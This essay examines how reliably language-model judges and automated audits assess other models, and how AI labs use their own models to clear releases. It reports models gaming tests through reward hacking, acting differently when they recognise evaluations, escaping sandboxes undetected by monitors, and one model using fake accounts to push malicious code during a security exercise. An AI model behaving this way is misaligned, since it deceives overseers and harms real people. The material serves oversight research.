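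## How reliable is a language model as a judge of other models?

AI companies do a safety review of their own when they decide whether to release a new model. They want to know how often it lies, flatters users or helps with crimes, but such behaviour may appear only once in hundreds of conversations. People can't read enough transcripts to find it. Companies therefore use judge models, which score or classify the behaviour of other models. They also use judges in training, where the scores shape what the new model learns.

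### How does a judge model work?

A typical evaluation has four steps:

1. The developer writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "the model claimed to have run a test that it never ran".
2. The judge model receives the rubric and a transcript of what the other model did.
3. The judge returns a score, such as 7 out of 10, or a label, such as "deceptive", often with a written reason.
4. People label a sample of transcripts themselves, and the developer compares their labels with the judge's.

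Developers can't measure how good a judge is on the same sample they used to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. With the same instructions, the judge matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 projects.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of judging. In direct scoring, the judge rates one output on a scale. In pairwise comparison, it sees two outputs and picks the better one. In rubric-based judging, it decides separately whether the output meets each criterion, yes or no. Pairwise comparison works well for ranking models but is of little use for a release decision, because both outputs may be dangerous.

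### Petri and Bloom

A judge can grade only the behaviour that appears in its transcripts. In automated auditing, one model provokes the behaviour by probing a second, and a third grades the result. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this called Petri in October 2025. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, describes how an audit runs:

1. A researcher writes a seed, a short description of what to test. One of the built-in seeds concerns flattery of a user who is having a manic episode.
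2. The auditor model invents the user and writes the instructions that the target model will receive. It also simulates any tools the target uses.
3. The auditor talks to the target for up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
4. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, and cites the messages that support each score.

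Anthropic's *Petri* first tested 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions, which drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds. Two auditor models ran every seed on each target, and judge models from three companies scored each of the 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Their absolute values depend on how many seeds invite each behaviour, so they do not measure how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

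In May 2026 Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see the results as neutral. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target model inside the software it is deployed in, with its real instructions and tools, which makes it harder for the model to tell that it is being tested.

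Petri tests for many kinds of misbehaviour, while its companion Bloom measures one kind in depth. Bloom has four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A model analyses a description of the behaviour, generates scenarios that might provoke it, and runs them with the target, after which a judge scores the transcripts. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Petri 3.0 includes a successor, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, which writes the seeds and scoring dimensions from a description of the behaviour and runs them with Petri's auditor and judge.

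Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models that had secret instructions to behave oddly. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instructions. The tenth had instructions to promote itself, but the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. However, as with errors planted in papers, behaviour added on purpose may be easier to find than behaviour that arises naturally.

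An audit's score depends on the auditor as well as the judge. In one of the Bloom tests, the target was told to become increasingly peppy. With the same judge throughout, its scores differed from the ordinary model's by only about 1 point when GPT-5 was the auditor, compared with about 6 points for other auditors. A low score can therefore mean that the auditor failed to provoke the behaviour. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that repeated audits are also hard to compare, because by default Petri's auditor improvises different users, data and tools each time.

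### Agreement with people, coverage and cost

Good model judges agree closely with people on fairly short texts with a clear rubric. *SciIntBench* (2026) had three people label 997 model responses to requests that tested norms of research integrity. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 90.8% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5% of those it judged. Agreement was lowest on responses to requests with a hidden purpose, but people also agreed least with one another on those responses.

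Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand for Bloom and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The developers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved the models' results. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could be from about 0.74 to 0.93. Claude judges almost never changed their scores when given the same transcript again, while GPT-5's scores varied much more.

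Judges also let developers test far more behaviour. Anthropic says a researcher can test a hypothesis about a model with minutes of hands-on work. Gupta and colleagues built tests of four behaviours and ran them on 16 models in only a few days, with 300 conversations for each model and behaviour.

Language model judges are also cheap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons for five judges released in 2026. A person spending three minutes on each comparison would need 50 hours for the same number. Audits cost more because the transcripts are longer and a model has to produce them first. A full set of Petri seeds typically takes a few hours to run.

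### Do order, length and tone still sway judges?

In 2023, researchers found that language models acting as judges tended to favour an answer because of its position, because it was longer, or because they had written it themselves. Lukassen and colleagues repeated tests of this kind on current models in October 2026.

To test for order effects, researchers swapped the positions of two answers and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that changed when they repeated the same question. For the two judges from the 2024 generation, the swap changed 37 in every 100 verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in every 100 by GPT-4o. For the five newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it changed at most 6 in every 100.

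Many developers still use older or smaller judges that they can run themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that swapping the order of the answers reversed the winner in 55.4% of cases. If the judges had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 50%, so the order must have determined many verdicts. A developer can ask for a verdict in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This removes the advantage of position, but it also discards any information the judge could have given about which answer in those pairs was better.

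GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five newer judges were biased against the better answer when it was padded. A developer who relies on older studies and corrects for a preference for long answers could make the newer judges' error worse.

Tone still affects judges' verdicts. In part of their study, Lukassen and colleagues used pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other. The five newer judges picked the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time when the answers were unchanged, but only 77% to 84% of the time when an answer was padded or rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. An emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may have been right.

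Cheaper judges may bring back an old fault, bias from the order in which answers are presented. Decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text, cost about 37 times less than the newer language models in the study and were about as accurate on unaltered answers. But answer order biased all eight decision models tested, changing up to 24% of verdicts.

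### Do models favour their own work?

A company that uses its own model to judge its next one risks biased results, because the judge may favour answers from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues measured this bias by having four judges assess the same answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other three judges. The effect remained after they controlled for human ratings of quality. Familiar wording may explain part of it, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, word by word, as text from other families.

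Pombal and colleagues looked for the same fault using criteria that software can check, such as whether a program passes a given test. GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to pass a failing program if it had written the program itself. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8. GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly overall, so its ratio of 20 reflects a small number of mistakes. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points, but several other judges were harsher on their own answers than on those of unrelated models. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

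Much of this apparent favouritism may arise because a model that gets a question wrong will often struggle to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges chose the substitute almost as often as their own. On average, this difficulty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier experiments had reported, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The judges were mostly older models, so the share could differ for current ones.

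A judge may pass a faulty answer because it favours its own style or because it can't solve the problem. A developer can address the first by using a judge from another company, but the second requires a more capable judge or an answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that harmful self-preference persists mainly on tasks the judge does badly, and that long reasoning before the verdict reduces it. But Roytburg and colleagues found little benefit from reasoning, and Pombal and colleagues found none on a test of instruction-following.

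The bias also appears when a model checks its own actions, as coding agents do when they review changes they have just made. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated an action as safer and more correct when they had just taken it than when they saw the same action without attribution. A developer who tests such a monitor on other models' actions would therefore overestimate how well it judges its own.

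### How much can a judge miss without anyone noticing?

Finding rare misbehaviour in a long transcript is harder than choosing between two short answers. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 examples of honest work and reward hacking, which means satisfying a test without doing the task, for instance by changing the test. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash each classified about 93% of the examples correctly, and wrongly flagged 2.2% and 3.5% of the honest ones, respectively. GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35% of the honest examples.

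For the four strongest models that completed the test, the share of reward hacking they caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two collections of long transcripts with tool use than on the other material. The collections also differed in their tasks and labelling methods, so length may not fully explain the gap. But *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar pattern with coding agents: judges agreed strongly with people on simple checks, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to tell whether it had followed its instructions throughout a long log.

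A transcript does not always contain the evidence a judge needs. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model 40 transcripts without the grading code or the records of how the agent had earned its score. The model missed 65% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. This was a small test of one model, but it is a good reason to give a judge the code and records too.

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 transcripts, and the target misbehaves in 1% of them. The judge catches 80% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. The second column shows what happens if the judge shares some of the target's blind spots, as models often do, and catches only 40%.

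| | Judge catches 80% | Judge catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Good transcripts flagged | 198 | 198 |
| Reported rate of misbehaviour | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Share of flags that are real | 29% | 17% |
| Bad transcripts missed | 20 | 60 |

The number of missed cases triples, but the reported rate barely changes because in both columns most flags are false alarms. In a test of 1,000 transcripts, the difference would be about 4 flags, which is less than the usual variation from chance.

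If people checked every flag, they would find 40 real cases instead of 80. They would also find 40 if the model had become twice as safe, so a developer can't tell which has happened by checking flags.

Developers can correct a reported rate for the judge's known errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that dates from 1978. If *d* is the share of misbehaviour that the judge catches and *f* is the share of good transcripts that it wrongly flags, then

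true rate = (reported rate − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

With the first judge, the formula gives (0.0278 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%, which is correct. If detection has fallen to 40% and the developer still uses the old figure of 80%, the formula gives (0.0238 − 0.02)/0.78, or about 0.5%. Misbehaviour then appears to have halved because the judge has become worse at detecting it.

When misbehaviour is rare, the formula also needs a precise value of *f*. If people label 1,000 transcripts as good and the judge wrongly flags 20 of them, the 95% margin of error on *f* is about 0.9 percentage points. Dividing by 0.78 gives a margin of about 1.1 points on the true rate, which is larger than the 1% the developer wants to measure.

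Detection is easier to measure directly, by running the judge on known cases, much as human reviewers are tested with planted errors. Of 50 transcripts with confirmed misbehaviour, a judge that catches 80% would flag about 40, and one that catches 40% would flag about 20. The transcripts should come from the model under test or one like it, since a judge may do well on other models' misbehaviour and still share this model's blind spots. They should also include cases that people found without the judge's help, or the test will leave out the kinds of misbehaviour the judge misses.

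### What does a model learn from a faulty judge?

When a judge supplies the reward in training, the model writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and the training process makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats thousands of times. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each score as a sum:

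judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging many judgments cancels out the judge's random errors but not its consistent biases, so a model's score can rise either because its answers improve or because it produces more of whatever the judge overrates, even if nobody intends this.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect in a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they asked three leading models from different companies whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

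| Judge used in training | Subject | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, training scores kept rising after the answers stopped improving. On a separate medical test, the model trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for points the answer only implied, and for being on roughly the right topic.

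A stronger judge also can't make up for a poor rubric. After a model was trained with the stronger judge, leading models that applied the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but those that judged without it preferred the original model's. The training had made answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model will exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with seven different judges. In one comparison, the model exploited the more accurate of two judges in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate judge in only one run. A flaw matters only if the model produces answers that trigger it and the judge accepts those answers. Before training, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rates at which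 these two things happened for each flaw. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it exploited the flaw with the highest product first. They had taught the model to produce answers that occasionally triggered the flaws, so the method still needs to be tested on flaws that arise naturally.

Developers can make a judge harder to exploit by changing what it rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model being trained can't rely on the same criteria every time. Leaving out 30% to 50% worked best, and scores from the training judge stayed close to their usual level.

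When a model has been trained to score well with a particular judge, a high score from that judge is weak evidence that the model is good. The developer needs other judges to check the result, and some of them should be people, because even a much stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

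## Can an AI lab rely on its own models to clear a new model for release?

People at AI labs still decide whether to release a model, but other models supply much of their evidence. The leading labs reach the decision in roughly four steps:

1. Staff test the new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and for misalignment, which means behaviour its developer did not intend.
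2. They compare the results with thresholds in the company's own safety policy. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards.
3. The company sets out the evidence in a system card, which it publishes with the model. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports covering all its models.
4. Senior people review the evidence and approve the release, add conditions or hold the model back.

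OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its 2025 version, has an internal Safety Advisory Group advise the company's leaders, who decide.

The thresholds leave a lot to judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable existing model, so its clearance depended on the earlier clearance being sound. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, graders estimated that biology teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biological threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but called such assessments "a function of vibes" and wanted to know what figure would have changed the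 decision.

A lab also has to decide whether to deploy a model internally, since its own staff may use it for months before public release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review before internal deployment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an unreleased model in that report, Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It had not gone through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release.

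### Which steps do models now perform?

Models help run the tests, search for past failures and even review the risk report. In Anthropic's audits, models play the users and grade the transcripts. The August report also describes automated monitoring of how staff use models inside the company.

Anthropic discovered that its bioweapon filters had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had used those platforms, producing around 133 million exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5 then read every message they had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This check could reveal Sonnet 5's false alarms, but finding misuse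 it had missed would have required people to read conversations it had not flagged.

In a second case, staff found an incident that an AI search had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan "relied on an agentic search", meaning that AI agents did the searching, and that it missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

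Mythos 5 also reviewed a draft of the August risk report. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 began by pointing out its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the section largely faithful. It also made criticisms:

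- One part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked in.
- Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that revealed a lot about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version.

Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but did not revise the report to address them. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time. A human sign-off that leaves acknowledged faults in place has the same weakness as any other check that nobody has to act on.

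The companies and their outside testers acknowledge some of the limits. Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it is typical to use one leading AI agent to monitor another, but warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

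### How does this gate differ from the others?

When an AI lab clears its own model for release, the same company is the applicant, the assessor and the main beneficiary. By contrast, research funders judge proposals written by others, and drug companies don't approve their own drugs. A lab earns money from approvals. The companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot also have a financial stake in their decisions, because they earn money from refusals, but CMS can at least audit and expel them.

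A lab also sets the standard its own models must meet. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. In 2026 the company changed the threshold to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. It says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but a company reviewing Medicare requests under WISeR cannot rewrite the coverage criteria after seeing which requests meet them.

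A false rejection mainly harms the lab, which can run more tests and decide again, but a false acceptance may harm people who have never used the model. Those people receive no decision letter and have nobody to appeal to. The most serious false acceptances are also too rare for a short trial to detect.

Labs have reasons to be careful, since a disaster would damage them too. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". According to Mythos 5's review, senior people had argued on both sides.

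### What if the model recognises the test?

An AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, whereas a clinical trial works partly because a drug can't. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars had a crude version of this in software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test ran. An AI model may develop similar behaviour without anyone designing it, by learning from training what a test looks like and which behaviour gets good marks.

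A model's suspicion that it is being tested may appear in its written reasoning or only in its internal activity. In its summary of the Mythos 5 tests, Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". Researchers therefore also look for internal signals associated with this suspicion.

By Anthropic's measure, evaluation awareness affected what Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This figure also comes from a model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signals connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice.

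AISI found a much higher rate when it tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two figures don't conflict, because the tests were different and a model can consider the possibility without acting on it.

Suppose a lab collects 3,000 transcripts and finds no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. But if the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and does so in a share *q* of the transcripts, only the rest provide evidence about ordinary use. The limit becomes

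3/[3,000 × (1 − *q*)]

| Share of tests the model recognises | Transcripts that still count | Rate of misbehaviour is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 43% | 1,710 | 0.18% |
| 96% | 120 | 2.5% |
| 100% | 0 | No limit |

This is the worst case, since a model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic wants Claude to behave consistently in this way and does not try to forbid it from suspecting tests. But the calculation is also optimistic, because it treats the unrecognised tests as a random sample. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the clearest written signs of awareness came mainly in the most extreme scenarios, such as one where a misaligned AI had supposedly stolen the model. If the tests a model fails to recognise are mostly mild, they reveal little about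 how it would behave when the stakes are high.

A lab can measure the effect by suppressing the internal signals of awareness and running the same tests again. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. Suppressing the signals increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card is that it gives little or no estimate of this effect, so readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

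### Mistaking the real world for a test

Models also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one of these runs the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

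In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies had similar problems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought nobody could get hurt, since a model can be just as wrong about this outside the laboratory.

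Evaluation awareness therefore weakens a clean result much more than a bad one, and it also makes improvement hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI studied the incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. The same question applies to Anthropic's other sandbox tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weak sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a large improvement if Mythos 5.2 behaves the same way outside a test.

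### What has outside review added?

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, with increasing access. In February, Anthropic judged the risk from models automating research to be very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the usual tests had become too easy for the models. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because other evidence supported it, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

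Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

METR had much better access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speed-up matters for release decisions because a model that accelerates research shortens the time available to check its successor. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. In the public version of its August report, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate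 just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By October, most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3 times nor 3 times would have surprised them. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

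The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive access to use the unreleased models. It had access to companies' internal models in an earlier pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

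### Who are the embedded assessors?

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

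OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

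Gyges is right about authority, since an assessor that can only publish can't stop a release. But METR's reviews show that publication can still expose claims the evidence doesn't support. There is also a risk in having METR review both companies, because a blind spot in its methods could let the same kind of fault get through at two leading labs.

A government evaluator could have powers that a company can't withdraw. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress in early December, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval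 before the release of an advanced model, which is closer to how the FDA regulates drugs. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Government evaluators would solve the problem of authority, but they would still have too many transcripts to read without models. They might end up using the same models as the lab.

### Must models check models?

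One argument for model reviewers is that there is too much material for people to read. Spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed after the security incidents would have taken people more than 400 working years. A random sample can't replace a full search for rare events. If people read 3,000 of the 133 million contractor exchanges and found no misuse, there could still be up to about 133,000 cases.

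Human reviewers may also lack the skill to notice what is wrong with work they couldn't do themselves. A model's written reasoning is becoming less useful, too. A Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes. That leaves a human with nothing to read, while another model might help to interpret the internal activity. And Mythos 5's criticisms of the risk report show that a company's own model sometimes finds fault with the company's work.

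The opposing argument is that these checks are not separate. A Claude model may grade the new model's answers in training, play the user in its audit, score the transcript, monitor it at work, search for its past failures and review the report used to declare it safe. Suppose a lab has five checks that each miss 20% of serious faults. If the misses are independent, about 0.03% of those faults get past all five. But if none of the lab's models can detect 5% of serious faults, at least that 5% will get past, however many such checks the lab adds.

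Anthropic has tested a related problem, whether Claude rates a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports a bias of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for that model. This is reassuring about favouritism, but a model that doesn't favour its own family can still miss a fault it shares with the model it is judging.

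Monitoring after release might catch what earlier checks missed, but AISI's results suggest that it is weakening too. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, and the monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning.

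Each argument is sound for a different use of a model's verdict. When a model flags a problem, people can read that transcript and decide whether the problem is real, so a shared blind spot does no harm. But nobody can confirm a report of no problems by reading a few transcripts. A lab can reasonably rely on its own models to find reasons to delay a release, but it has much weaker grounds for clearing a release because they found nothing, especially if the new model usually recognises that it is being tested.

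### What evidence should change people's minds?

People who trust model reviewers should want to know how often the checks miss the same problems. A lab could collect cases of misbehaviour that were found without its models' help, whether by people, by outside researchers or through real incidents, and run all its model-based checks on them. If several checks miss the same cases, they provide far less assurance than the same number of independent checks would. The missing transcripts that turned up while Anthropic was preparing files for METR are one such case, though the fault there was in choosing what to search.

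Sceptics should worry much less about a shared blind spot if a lab's models caught nearly everything that others had found, over several generations and in models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide a fault. They should also give more weight to clean results if suppressing a model's awareness of the test did not change its behaviour.

The best evidence would come from comparing what labs conclude before a release with what happens afterwards. Before the AISI incident, Anthropic had found in testing that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, but rated its behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. When Anthropic and AISI studied the incident, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Anthropic had identified the right kind of fault but underestimated how much worse it was in this model. AISI's exercise ran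 without the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's general-release models, so it is not a fair measure of ordinary use, and one model can't establish a pattern. Labs could publish this comparison of pre-release findings and later behaviour for every model they release.
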